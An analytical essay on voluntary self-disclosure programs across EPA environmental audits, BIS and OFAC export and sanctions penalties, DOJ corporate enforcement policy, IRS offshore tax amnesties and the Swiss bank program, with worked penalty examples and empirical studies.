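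The way EPA calculates the discount may explain much of this. A company that discloses still has to pay back what it saved by not complying, so it gains only if the share of the penalty that EPA waives is larger than its chance of escaping detection. For GTE, the punitive part was $2.38 million and the savings were $52,264, so EPA could waive 98% of the total. Confessing made sense if GTE thought its chance of getting caught was more than about 2%. Pfaff and Sanchirico had savings figures for seven other disclosed cases, and in one of them the savings were about two-thirds of the penalty. A company in that position would gain from confessing only if it thought its chance of getting caught was more than about two in three.

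A company saves some clerical work by not filing a form, but it might save millions by not installing a filter. So the rule that stops companies from profiting by late compliance also removes most of the reward for disclosing the violations that save the most money. Other explanations are compatible with this one. Missing forms are probably easier for a company to find than leaks. They are also safer to admit, because private plaintiffs generally can't sue over a reporting failure once a company has corrected and disclosed it, while admitting emissions can support a claim for the harm they caused.

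The same pattern seems to have persisted. Winston & Strawn reported in 2018 that more than half of the disclosures made through the portal still involved the emergency planning law. Hearing about missing forms may still help EPA if it frees staff to pursue larger violations. But Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that staff could instead spend their time on confessions they wouldn't have chosen to investigate, as in the cartel model where confessions from dying cartels crowd out work on active ones.

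### Fewer inspections for those that confess

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that some companies may disclose small violations to keep inspectors away from large ones. This works only if disclosure reduces inspections. In 1986, EPA said that promising fewer inspections to companies that audit themselves was "fraught with legal and policy obstacles".

Stafford tested whether it happens anyway. Of about 631,000 hazardous waste sites in her data, 325 had disclosed a violation in 2001, and she estimated how much disclosing changed their chance of an inspection in 2002. The table shows her estimates for a typical site of each kind.

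| Type of site | Chance of inspection without disclosure | Chance after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No violations detected in 1997–2001 | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one violation detected in 1997–2001 | 15.33% | 0.08% |

On average, a disclosure cut a site's chance of inspection by four-fifths. Sites with bad records gained most, because inspectors would otherwise have visited them about ten times as often as sites with good records. Stafford calls the result an "enforcement holiday", during which a company could commit more serious violations. She thinks the risk is small while so few sites disclose, but advertising the benefit to attract more disclosures would increase it.

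Stafford's exact figures are uncertain. Sites that disclose differ in other ways from sites that don't, so she had to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of those differences. To do this, she assumed that state immunity laws change how often companies disclose but not how often inspectors visit. She found no sign in her data that this was wrong, but Guerrero and Innes found that sweeping immunity led to more inspections. If that also happened at hazardous waste sites, her estimates could be off. Only 325 sites disclosed, so an estimate as low as 0.04% is best read as "much lower" rather than as an exact figure.

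Fewer inspections would be sensible for companies that report their own violations if those companies then improve. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that reported themselves, and that these companies went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. They concluded that the reduced scrutiny was justified. Self-reporting may not have caused the improvement, since managers who have already decided to clean up are more likely to confess. Even so, a regulator can use self-reports to decide where to send its inspectors.

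An earlier version of the study, from 2008, was less reassuring. Toffel and Short reported that accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution became less common at facilities that committed to policing themselves, and that regulators scrutinized those facilities less. But they found strong evidence of both effects only at facilities with clean records, not at those with a history of problems.

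Stafford's finding that inspections fell most at sites with bad records conflicts with Toffel and Short's account, in which regulators relax only where the evidence shows that they can. If Stafford is right, regulators are reducing inspections most at the sites that have shown the least sign of reform. Either way, a minor disclosure gives a regulator little reason to reduce inspections at a site with a bad record. The regulator can waive the fine for the disclosed violation and still send an inspector to look for others.

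Inspections also seem to matter after a company has reported its own violations. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that a later study by Short and Toffel found that surveillance does more than the threat of sanctions to make companies keep their promises to police themselves. Short suggests that activists can provide some of that surveillance, which is harder if a privilege keeps the audits secret.

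EPA's recent direction will test how far self-reporting depends on the fear of inspection. D'Angelo and Green (2025), in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, write that the agency now appears to favor voluntary disclosure and help with compliance over adversarial enforcement. If companies conclude that inspections have become less likely, fewer will find it worthwhile to report their own violations. By Pfaff and Sanchirico's rule, the companies that saved the most by breaking the law should stop disclosing first, and those that only failed to file forms should stop last.

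## Voluntary disclosure in export control and sanctions enforcement

American agencies that enforce export controls and economic sanctions have more trouble detecting violations than EPA does. Inspectors can visit a polluting factory, but a computer chip may pass through a distributor in one country and a reseller in another before it reaches a data center that no American official can enter. These agencies therefore rely heavily on what companies tell them, and offer smaller penalties to companies that report their own violations.

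Export control and sanctions enforcement comes closest, among systems that reward self-reporting, to what an agreement on AI would need, partly because it covers the same goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, controls the advanced chips that developers use to train AI models. In May 2026 it confirmed that these chips need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Officials disagreed about whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could previously buy the chips without a license, so a company that sold to a subsidiary earlier may not know whether it has a violation to disclose. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a November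 2026 rule that adds controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centers that sell remote access to computing power.

The violations can also involve more than one country. In January 2026 BIS fined Exyte, a German engineering company, because its Chinese affiliate had arranged for suppliers in China to deliver parts to a Chinese chipmaker (Mondaq, *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company For "Causing" EAR99-Related Violations*). The parts stayed in China throughout the violation.

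Export control and sanctions enforcers must consider security as well as punishment. If a competition authority learns of a cartel a year late, it can still fine the members, and their customers can still sue. But if an export authority learns a year late that a foreign weapons laboratory has obtained controlled chips, fining the seller does not get the chips back. When a shipment has left the United States without a license and might still be stopped, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants the company to contact its enforcement office immediately, without waiting to put anything in writing.

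### One sale and four penalties

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces economic sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular governments, companies and people. Under OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), the starting amount of a civil penalty depends on whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily and whether the case is egregious, meaning particularly serious. OFAC decides whether a case is egregious mainly by considering whether the company broke the law willfully or recklessly and whether its managers knew.

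Suppose an American company sells $20,000 of pumps to a sanctioned buyer, and the legal maximum penalty for the violation is $250,000, about what it was when OFAC wrote the guidelines. (OFAC must by law adjust its penalty amounts every year, so the current figure is different.) The starting amounts are then as follows.

| | The company disclosed the sale | OFAC learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
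| **Not egregious** | $10,000, half the value of the sale | $25,000, a fixed amount |
| **Egregious** | $125,000, half the legal maximum | $250,000, the legal maximum |

The $25,000 figure comes from a schedule reproduced in an annotated edition of OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*. That amount applies to any sale worth at least $10,000 but less than $25,000, so disclosure cuts the penalty by 60% on a sale of $20,000 and by 80% on one of $10,000. In an egregious case, disclosure cuts the penalty by half.

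Whether OFAC classifies a case as egregious affects the penalty much more than whether the company disclosed it. If OFAC finds the case egregious, the penalty rises tenfold for a company that did not disclose and more than twelvefold for one that did. A company whose sales manager knew about the sanctions and went ahead could disclose the violation and still pay five times as much as a company that made an innocent mistake and got caught.

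OFAC also takes 25–40% off the penalty for a company that didn't disclose but cooperated substantially after OFAC contacted it. With the full 40% off, the silent company in the first row pays $15,000, only $5,000 more than if it had disclosed. Ignoring exposure costs, a company that would cooperate if caught can expect to pay less by disclosing an innocent mistake only if it thinks its chance of discovery is above two in three. For an egregious violation, the threshold is five in six. Both thresholds fall if OFAC gives the disclosing company further credit for its own cooperation, which the guidelines allow. OFAC's offer is still weaker than cartel immunity, which removes the whole fine.

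A company can also lose the discount through no fault of its own. If its bank blocks a payment connected to the violation, the bank has to report that to OFAC, and the company's own disclosure then doesn't count as voluntary, even if it arrived first. Banks, securities firms and a trade group all objected to this rule, each arguing that it harmed their own industry most. They wanted OFAC to reward any company that reported in good faith. OFAC replied that it couldn't tell good faith from bad, and that the discount exists to encourage reports of violations it wouldn't otherwise learn about.

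That reasoning fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory, in which a violator who is almost certain to be discovered needs little or no discount. But a company deciding whether to confess can't be sure whether its bank will report, and the disclosure still counts if the bank doesn't. Similar uncertainty kept applicants away from the first American cartel leniency program.

### First notice and full account

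The Commerce Department's test is a little more generous than OFAC's. Under BIS's regulation, *Voluntary self-disclosure*, a report counts as voluntary unless an American agency has already received substantially the same information from another source and has opened an inquiry. A tip that nobody has acted on therefore doesn't disqualify the company. At OFAC, a company is disqualified if a government official has already discovered the violation. Neither agency gives a company credit for a disclosure that an employee makes without senior management's approval.

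A company that finds a significant violation sends BIS a short notice as soon as possible, with a general description of what went wrong. It then has 180 days to deliver a full account with supporting documents. BIS recommends the company review five years of exports. If the account arrives on time, BIS treats everything in it as disclosed on the date of the first notice, including violations that weren't in the notice.

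The first notice therefore works much like a marker in a cartel case, except that it doesn't hold a place in a queue, since any number of companies can qualify. Companies can still end up racing to disclose, because the full account has to name everyone involved in the violation. If an exporter names its distributor and BIS starts to investigate, the distributor can no longer disclose voluntarily.

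BIS handles minor violations through a fast track. It counts a violation as minor if there are no aggravating factors. Examples include making an immaterial error in an export filing or losing records in a flood. The company can send a brief description and combine a quarter's violations in one submission. BIS generally answers within 60 days, either taking no action or sending a warning letter.

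For larger cases, BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* has a table like OFAC's, but BIS's amounts are ceilings. For an unlicensed $10 million sale of chip-making equipment, the legal maximum is twice the value of the sale, or $20 million.

| | The company disclosed the sale | BIS learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
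| **Egregious** | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

On a sale this large, a company that discloses an egregious violation can pay as much as one caught committing an ordinary violation. In deciding what is egregious, OFAC emphasizes willfulness and awareness, while BIS also gives substantial weight to harm to the aims of the controls, including national security. BIS is therefore more likely than OFAC to judge a careless shipment of a very sensitive item egregious. This is hard to call unfair, but it means that BIS offers its worst terms for the violations it most needs to hear about. EPA goes further and gives no relief when a violation has caused serious harm.

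Disclosing a violation has another drawback that the penalty table doesn't show. American law forbids a company to service, repair, store or transfer an item once it knows that someone exported the item illegally. A company that has disclosed a violation clearly has this knowledge, so it needs permission from BIS before it can, for example, send an engineer to fix the machine it sold. Until it gets permission, it may have to stop supporting a customer. Since 2024, a company that only wants to bring the item back to the United States has only had to notify BIS. This arrangement is sensible and might also suit undeclared chips under a future treaty.

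The regulation gives companies no enforceable right to these benefits. BIS decides how much weight to give a disclosure, and aggravating factors can outweigh it.

### Making silence an aggravating factor

Until recently, a company that found a violation and didn't report it gave up the penalty discount for disclosure but risked no additional penalty for staying silent. In April 2023 Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced in a memorandum that BIS would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. The memorandum also covered reports about other companies' violations, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. BIS added both policies to its regulations in September 2024.

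BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), which announced the change, gives a security reason for it. A company that hides a violation can make the damage worse, because the government loses the chance to limit the consequences in ways the company can't. The notice adds that if a company stays silent, BIS may now charge it over conduct that would otherwise have led only to a warning letter.

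The new factor should persuade some companies to disclose when the discount alone would not. In the $10 million example, a company with an ordinary violation pays at most $5 million if it confesses and $10 million if caught, so it confesses if it thinks its chance of discovery is at least 50%. If BIS raises the penalty for deliberate silence by half, to $15 million, the threshold falls to 33%. The largest increase the law allows, to $20 million, would lower it to 25%. A company that has hidden its shipments well enough that its chance of discovery is 10% still does better to stay silent. The factor also cannot raise the penalty in an egregious case where BIS already intends to charge the maximum.

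BIS's policy of punishing deliberate nondisclosure also applies only to companies that know of a violation. BIS defines a deliberate decision as one by a company that "uncovers" a significant violation and then chooses not to file. A company that never reviews its exports can't make that decision, which gives companies a new reason not to review them. Pfaff and Sanchirico found the same problem in environmental audits. BIS partly offsets this by also considering whether a company had reason to know of the violation and whether its compliance program was adequate.

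Lawyers at Vinson & Elkins point out that the export rules contain no duty to report a violation. Staying silent is not a separate violation unless some other law required the report. BIS penalizes silence while keeping disclosure formally voluntary. This matters because a company may get no credit from prosecutors for a report it was already obliged to make. A drafter who wants to encourage early reports and reward them could copy this approach.

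The same rule change abolished a cap on penalties. Before September 2024, a company that disclosed an ordinary violation could owe no more than $125,000 for it. BIS gave the example of a $100 million transaction, for which the maximum penalty after disclosure rose from that cap to $50 million. BIS thought the old cap was too low to deter violations or make companies invest in compliance, and it was probably right. Raising penalties only for companies that disclosed would have made disclosure less attractive, but the rule also removed the cap on ordinary undisclosed violations. Disclosure still halves the penalty, though the amount being halved can now be much larger.

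BIS's 2024 rule also removed fixed percentage reductions, such as up to 25% for a first offense, because companies had come to assume they were entitled to them. The change gave officials more flexibility, but lawyers can now tell exporters less about what penalty to expect. The Justice Department did the opposite for cartels in 1993, when it gave up discretion in order to reassure applicants.

### Credit for reporting another company

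A company can also earn credit by reporting somebody else. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a report about others that leads to enforcement counts as exceptional cooperation under the 2024 rule, and exceptional cooperation is one of the factors that reduce a penalty. The credit can apply to an unrelated case. Suppose a chip distributor tells BIS that a rival is selling large orders to a company with no office and no employees, and the tip leads to enforcement. If the distributor's own staff ship something without a license two years later, BIS will count the tip in the distributor's favor.

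Cartel programs get evidence from members of the same conspiracy, while the export rule draws on companies that took no part in the violation and know about it because they compete for the same customers. These companies also have a commercial motive to report, since a rival that ignores the rules takes sales from those that follow them. If enough of them report, a violator acting alone risks being exposed by its competitors as well as by inspectors.

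The credit for tips has no stated size, and it helps only companies that have broken the rules or expect to. An honest distributor has little to gain from reporting a competitor, other than seeing it investigated. Tips can also be wrong or malicious, and BIS staff have to check them. BIS has not published figures, comparable to those for cartels, on how many good tips it has received this way.

### Rising penalties since 2025

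As of August 2026, BIS hadn't amended its penalty guidelines since the September 2024 rule. Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases nonetheless rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

A few cases account for much of this rise. In July 2025 BIS fined Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, $95 million for sales to Chinese parties that BIS linked to nuclear weapons work. That was nearly nine-tenths of BIS's $108 million in civil penalties for the fiscal year. The other 52 actions averaged about $250,000. The total therefore overstates the risk to a company with a modest violation and understates the risk to a large chip company.

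Detection probably matters more to voluntary disclosure than the fines do. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries, most of them after the goods had shipped. That is a small number relative to all American exports, though BIS presumably checks the buyers it worries about most.

*Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that government training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen, and that bills before Congress could raise fines further. Higher fines give companies more reason to disclose violations they know about, but with less outreach, more companies won't know they have broken the rules.

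### The criminal side

Willful violations of export controls and sanctions are crimes, and disclosing a violation to BIS does not protect a company from prosecution. BIS can refer a self-disclosed case to the Justice Department. It then tells prosecutors about the disclosure and leaves them to decide how much weight to give it. A company that reports only to BIS could therefore give prosecutors the evidence against it without receiving any leniency from them.

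Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that the Department of Justice's March 2026 policy replaced the separate policies of its divisions and regional offices, except for the Antitrust Division's program for cartels. A company that meets the policy's conditions avoids prosecution, but it has to disclose to the right part of the department. For national security matters, that is the National Security Division, which issued its own guidance on March 30.

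Companies that do not meet all the requirements receive smaller benefits. AGG, another law firm, describes three tiers. In the second, for companies that narrowly miss the requirements for the first, prosecutors offer an agreement not to prosecute that lasts less than three years and requires no outside monitor. The fine is 50–75% below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *DOJ Unifies Corporate Self-Disclosure Policy Across the Department*. If the range starts at $40 million, the company pays $10–20 million. Companies in the third tier can expect smaller reductions.

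The near-miss tier makes disclosure less risky. A company that discloses in good faith and then learns that prosecutors had already heard about the matter loses its immunity but can still expect a large reduction in its penalty. In cartel cases, by contrast, a company that just misses leniency has to negotiate a plea.

### Three companies and two Chinese customers

The German manufacturer Bosch was the first company to benefit from the policy in a national security case. Two of its subsidiaries had sent foreign-made sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without American licenses. Bosch told the National Security Division before finishing its own investigation, and prosecutors declined to prosecute. Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports that BIS still imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million, half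 the value of the exports. That is the maximum in BIS's penalty table for a disclosed violation that isn't egregious. If BIS had discovered the sales itself, the maximum would have been about $72 million, or $144 million if it judged the case egregious.

Exyte and Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, offer a closer comparison because both cases involved the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and much the same months of 2021 and 2022. SMIC was on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to which American goods can't be sent without a license. Exyte disclosed its violations. Applied Materials shipped ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon, to South Korea for assembly and testing and then on to SMIC, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026), an individual's online guide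 for company lawyers, is the only account that explicitly states that Applied Materials made no voluntary disclosure, so this detail is less certain than the amounts.

| Company | Goods | Disclosed | Value of the goods | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Sensors and software for Huawei | Yes | About $72 million | About $36 million |
| Exyte | Flowmeters, pressure gauges and other parts for an SMIC plant | Yes | $2.85 million | $1.5 million |
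| Applied Materials | Ion implanters for SMIC | No, according to Long | At least $118 million | About $252 million |

The two companies that disclosed paid about half the value of the goods. Applied Materials did not disclose and paid about twice the value, a penalty BIS described as reflecting the legal maximum. If the company had disclosed and BIS had judged the case just as harshly, the maximum penalty would have been half as large, so not disclosing may have cost it around $126 million.

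But disclosure can explain only part of the fourfold gap. Exyte's parts were ordinary industrial goods that weren't on any list of sensitive items, and unaffiliated distributors had delivered them. Ion implanters are much closer to what the controls are meant to keep from SMIC, so BIS would probably have punished Applied Materials more severely anyway. Applied Materials may also have believed that it was following the rules. BIS rejected the reasoning, familiar from customs law, that further work in South Korea could take the machines outside the American rules. A company that relies on such reasoning doesn't think it has a violation to disclose, so a discount won't lead it to come forward.

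Exyte's case also discouraged some lawyers, because the company confessed to indirect responsibility for deliveries of low-risk goods, cooperated, and still received a public penalty. But it probably avoided a worse one. BIS can ban a company from exporting any American goods, which could cost an engineering company that builds chip plants far more than $1.5 million.

### Counting the disclosures

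Most companies that disclose to BIS pay nothing. Export Law Blog published these figures for the mid-2000s.

| Year | Filed | Resolved | No violation found | Warning letter | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 78 | 63 | 18 | 37 | 8 |
| 2005 | 148 | 98 | 44 | 52 | 2 |

In 2004, 87% of the resolved cases closed without a penalty, and in 2005, 98% did. An archived copy of BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* gives 97% for fiscal 2005, though it divides the cases differently between warning letters and findings of no violation. BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Cases* gives 100% for fiscal 2006. When OFAC issued its guidelines in 2009, it expected about 125 companies and individuals a year to disclose sanctions violations.

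These figures are old, but the pattern seems to have lasted. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024) reports that the vast majority of disclosures still ended in warning letters. Pearce, one of the practitioners it quotes, compared them to the sunfish an angler catches while hoping for something better. Poling, of the law firm Akin Gump, advised companies not to rush to disclose everything, partly because nobody outside BIS knows how it separates minor violations from serious ones.

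A 97% chance of paying nothing may overstate how much companies save by disclosing. If most of the disclosed violations were clerical, BIS would probably have closed them without a penalty however it had learned of them. EPA's experience with missing forms makes this the likelier explanation. The counts also leave out companies that stayed silent, so they can't be used to work out what share of violators disclose, or whether the serious ones do.

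Disclosures rose from 78 in 2004 to 148 in 2005, perhaps because companies responded to lenient treatment, learned more about the rules, or simply exported more. The fast track provides a slightly better test because it began in 2022 with a single change, a promise to answer minor disclosures within 60 days. Axelrod said in 2023 that it had sped up minor cases but hadn't changed the number of disclosures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and the trade newsletter WTTL also reported no material change. This first-year result is weak evidence of whether a bigger discount would lead companies to disclose serious violations, since the fast track covers only violations that were unlikely to lead to a penalty anyway.

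None of these counts or settlements isolates the effect of disclosure on what a company pays. BIS's table halves the ceiling for companies that disclose, but officials then adjust the amount for many other factors, and they also decide which cases are egregious. A study would have to compare similar violations that BIS learned of in different ways. It would have to include warning letters as well as published settlements, because most of the companies that disclosed would otherwise be left out. The September 2024 rule change is not a clean test of whether penalizing silence increases disclosure, because BIS removed its penalty caps on the same day and fines rose steeply the following year, and any of the three could have caused a rise in disclosures.

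## Amnesties open for a limited time

Unlike a leniency program, an amnesty is open only for a limited time. Governments usually offer one when they are about to enforce a rule more strictly, so that people can settle old violations first.

It isn't obvious why anyone would accept an amnesty. People who hid money abroad presumably weighed the risk first, so a chance to pay the tax after all is worth nothing to them unless something has changed. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2017) reviews earlier work on this question. Malik and Schwab suggested that evading tax bothers some people more than they expected. Stella predicted that amnesties would rarely raise extra revenue, and Alm and Beck found the same in revenue data.

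A rise in the probability of detection is a more promising change, but people must then believe that the amnesty won't be repeated. Suppose a taxpayer would lose $200,000 if caught and can settle for $60,000 under an amnesty. The government has just announced a crackdown, which the taxpayer thinks is equally likely to be real, with a 70% chance of discovery, or empty, with a 10% chance. Staying silent would cost $80,000 on average, so the taxpayer should settle if they expect no later amnesty.

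Now suppose the taxpayer expects a second amnesty on the same terms next year, when it will be clear whether the crackdown was real. If it was, the taxpayer settles then for $60,000. If it wasn't, the taxpayer stays silent at an expected cost of $20,000. Ignoring the risk of discovery in the meantime, waiting costs $40,000 on average, so the taxpayer should turn down the first offer.

### American offshore accounts

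For decades Americans could hide money in a foreign bank at little risk, because secrecy laws kept the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from learning about the account. In 2008 Bradley Birkenfeld, a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS, revealed that the bank was helping American customers evade tax, and a federal judge let the IRS demand customer records without first naming the customers. UBS agreed in February 2009 to pay $780 million, and the Swiss and American governments later agreed that the IRS would get the names of 4,450 of the bank's 52,000 American customers (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2018, *Taxing Hidden Wealth*). In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened sanctions against countries that refused to share bank information, and almost every tax haven agreed to answer requests about specific taxpayers.

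The IRS opened its first offshore disclosure program in March 2009 and closed it in October. Participants paid six years of back taxes with interest, plus penalties of 20% of the unpaid tax and 20% of the value of the hidden assets. In return, they avoided criminal prosecution and the usual penalty for willfully hiding an account, which was the greater of $100,000 or half the balance for each violation. People already under investigation could not join.

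This was only a partial amnesty. The median participant had an account of about $569,000. The median penalty was about $108,000, nearly seven times the median bill for tax and interest.

| Program | Open | Penalty on hidden assets | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | March to October 2009 | 20% | About 15,000 |
| 2011 | February to September 2011 | 25% | About 18,000 |
| 2012, revised in 2014 | January 2012 to September 2018 | 27.5% at first | About 23,000 |

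In 2009 the IRS warned that anyone who missed the deadline for its amnesty ran "a substantial risk" that the terms would be gone or "less beneficial". Sixteen months after that program closed, the IRS opened another, and the third had no closing date for its first six years. The terms did get worse, and waiting from 2009 to 2011 cost the owner of the median account an extra 5% of its value, or about $28,000. But waiting also gave that owner more than a year to see how serious the crackdown was. The IRS later eased the terms for small accounts and unintentional violations, and did so retroactively so that the first participants wouldn't regret joining early.

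By the time the IRS (2018) announced the closing date of its main offshore disclosure program, more than 56,000 taxpayers had used it and paid $11.1 billion, and disclosures had fallen to 600 a year. Another 65,000 had used a "streamlined" procedure, which was for people who might not have known their obligations and stayed open after the main program closed. Based on figures in the IRS's *Offshore Voluntary Compliance Efforts Top $10 Billion* (2016), people paid an average of about $177,000 in the main program and $9,400 in the streamlined one.

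### The people who declined the amnesty

Many Americans began declaring foreign accounts without joining any program. In a 2020 journal article, Johannesen and colleagues identified these people through confidential tax records. US taxpayers with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must report the accounts each year on a form separate from their tax return. The researchers counted US residents who filed this form after at least three years of not filing it, and added the participants in the official program.

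From 2005 to 2008, about 40,000 people a year reported a foreign account for the first time, many of whom had probably just opened it. In 2009 the number jumped to about 90,000. Only 15,000 of the extra 50,000 joined the program. The other 35,000 started reporting without joining, which the study calls quiet disclosure.

Some of the 35,000 had probably paid all their taxes and learned of the form from the publicity. The IRS told such people to file late forms and stay out of the program. But the number of first-time filers with an account in a tax haven tripled, while the number without one rose by 65%. In the Cayman Islands, the number of first-time filers with accounts rose from about 300 to about 4,500. The number of filers living abroad, who have ordinary reasons to hold a foreign account, barely increased.

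They also reported more investment income on their tax returns. The researchers compared new filers with people who had reported the same number of foreign accounts every year from 2006 to 2009. In the year after disclosure, the interest, dividends and capital gains that program participants reported rose by about 112% relative to this group. Among the other first-time filers the rise was about 63%, even though roughly half of them would probably have filed anyway. Wages didn't rise, and the extra interest and dividends were mostly income that American banks had not reported to the IRS.

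Quiet disclosure was risky but often sensible. If the worst outcome were a single penalty of half the account, quiet disclosure would cost less on average than the program's 20% penalty unless the chance of discovery were above 40%. The risk of prison or several penalties lowers that threshold, so the program should have attracted the people who felt most at risk. About 45% of participants had a Swiss account, compared with fewer than 10% of the people whom the crackdown pushed into filing outside the program. About 10% of that second group had a Cayman account, while almost no participants did.

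The quiet disclosers still paid tax from then on. Johannesen and colleagues estimate that the crackdown raised revenue by $0.6–1.2 billion a year, most of it from outside the program. But quiet disclosers did not tell the IRS which banks and advisers had helped them, as participants had to.

The study measures the effect of the whole crackdown, including the UBS case, the new agreements with tax havens and the amnesty, so it can't show how many people would have come forward without an amnesty. It also assumes that 2009 would otherwise have looked like 2008, which is plausible given how steady the earlier numbers were. Since 70% of those who came forward turned the amnesty down, fear of discovery was probably the main motive. Even so, the disclosed accounts held about $100 billion, roughly a tenth of what Americans are thought to have held offshore.

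### Whether the offer encouraged new evasion

Langenmayr studied people who had not yet decided whether to evade taxes. In her model, nobody knows in advance how likely detection will be, so the option to disclose later gives people a way out if the risk turns out to be high.

Suppose someone owes $100 in tax and would pay $300 if caught. There is a 70% chance that the probability of detection stays at 10% and a 30% chance that it rises to 50%, perhaps because a bank employee sells a customer list. Without an amnesty, evasion costs $66 on average. With an amnesty that lets the person wait to see whether detection rises and then settle for $100, it costs $51. People differ in how much cheating troubles them, so some who wouldn't evade to save $34 will evade to save $49. A settlement price of $150 would remove the gain from the amnesty, because it equals the expected cost of not confessing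 when the probability of detection is 50%.

Langenmayr nevertheless concludes that a government interested in revenue should charge less than this, because confessions save work. She surveyed German tax offices, and about 60% of her 18 respondents said that a case took much less effort after a disclosure. Based on their estimates, assessing a case cost an average of about €2,600 with a disclosure and €22,400 without one. The saving is large compared with the €38,000–51,000 that an average disclosure brought in. However, the survey is small, and some offices reported that disclosures took more work because staff had to check them.

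She then tested whether the 2009 American program increased evasion, using banking data on US residents' deposits in about a dozen offshore centers, including the Cayman Islands, Jersey and Singapore. For comparison she built a "synthetic" United States, a weighted mix of countries whose offshore deposits had followed a similar path to America's before 2009. Canada made up 77% of it, and Austria, Luxembourg and Sweden the rest. American deposits fell less than the comparison group's after the program opened, and the gap widened once it had closed. She repeated the exercise for other countries, as if each had introduced a program, and the American gap was unusually large by comparison. She concludes that the offer increased evasion.

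Langenmayr's test is less convincing than her model. Her offshore centers do not include Switzerland, where participants in the 2009 program held 42% of their accounts. If Americans responded to the UBS case by moving money from Switzerland to Singapore, their deposits in her data would rise without any new evasion. Deposits also stay in the data after their owners declare them, and Johannesen and colleagues show that many did declare them. Langenmayr notes that the euro crisis may have reduced deposits from the three European countries in her comparison group.

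The 2009 program was also temporary, and she has to argue that it led people to expect others. That turned out to be right, so her study is about the cost of an amnesty that people don't believe is the last.

### Sorting the Swiss banks

Americans who left banks under investigation often moved their money to other banks they thought safer. In August 2013 the US Department of Justice offered those other banks a way to settle. Its *Joint Statement* with the Swiss finance ministry sorted banks into four categories.

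| Category | Which banks | What they could get | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Already under criminal investigation | Nothing; the program excluded them | Separate criminal cases |
| 2 | Had reason to think they had committed tax offenses | An agreement not to prosecute, in return for a penalty and full cooperation | 80 agreements and more than $1.36 billion |
| 3 | Could show through an independent investigation that they had committed none | A letter stating that they were not a target | Four banks and one bank cooperative |
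| 4 | Met certain compliance criteria under a new American reporting law | The same letter | None |

The results come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Reaches Final Resolutions Under Swiss Bank Program*. The program excluded 14 institutions that prosecutors were already investigating when it opened. This follows the same logic as cartel leniency, which loses its value once the authority has the evidence. The program also excluded individuals, and a bank had to name the people who had run its American business. A bank that confessed therefore exposed its staff to possible prosecution, whereas a company that reports a cartel early protects staff who cooperate.

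A bank owed 20% of the peak value of undeclared accounts that existed on August 1, 2008, 30% for those opened in the next seven months, and 50% for those opened after February 2009, when the UBS case had become public. Banks that had accepted money leaving UBS therefore paid the highest rates on it. A bank with $100 million in the first group, $20 million in the second and $10 million in the third owed $31 million.

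A bank could reduce its penalty by showing that a customer had declared the account to the IRS, including through a disclosure program the bank had told them about. Banks therefore had a financial reason to press their customers to confess. Participating banks also had to report which banks had sent them money or received money from closed accounts, so a bank that did not participate could expect those that did to expose it. This put banks under some of the same pressure that cartel members feel from one another.

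Under Swiss secrecy law, UBS executives would have faced criminal charges at home for handing over customer lists, so Switzerland had to confirm that its law would let banks take part. An amnesty for foreign companies may be useless if their own government punishes them for confessing.

Banks seeking the second category had to apply by December 31, 2013, and 106 did, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *June 2014 Update on the Tax Division’s Program for Non-Prosecution Agreements* (2014). That was about a third of Swiss banks, according to Financial Advisor's *Swiss Banks Seek Tax Amnesty as One Third Accept U.S. Offer*. The department had promised not to open new investigations before the deadline. *The Tax Division’s further comments about the Program for Non-Prosecution Agreements* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2014) confirmed that the department could then investigate any bank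 that had missed the deadline or dropped out.

The banks that signed paid about $17 million each on average. Julius Baer, which was already under investigation, expected to pay about $547 million, according to Accounting Today's *Last Swiss Bank Settles in $1.37 Billion Tax Evasion Program*. It was one of the larger private banks, so the comparison exaggerates how much being shut out added to a bank's penalty. The figures also don't show how many guilty banks never came forward and weren't caught.

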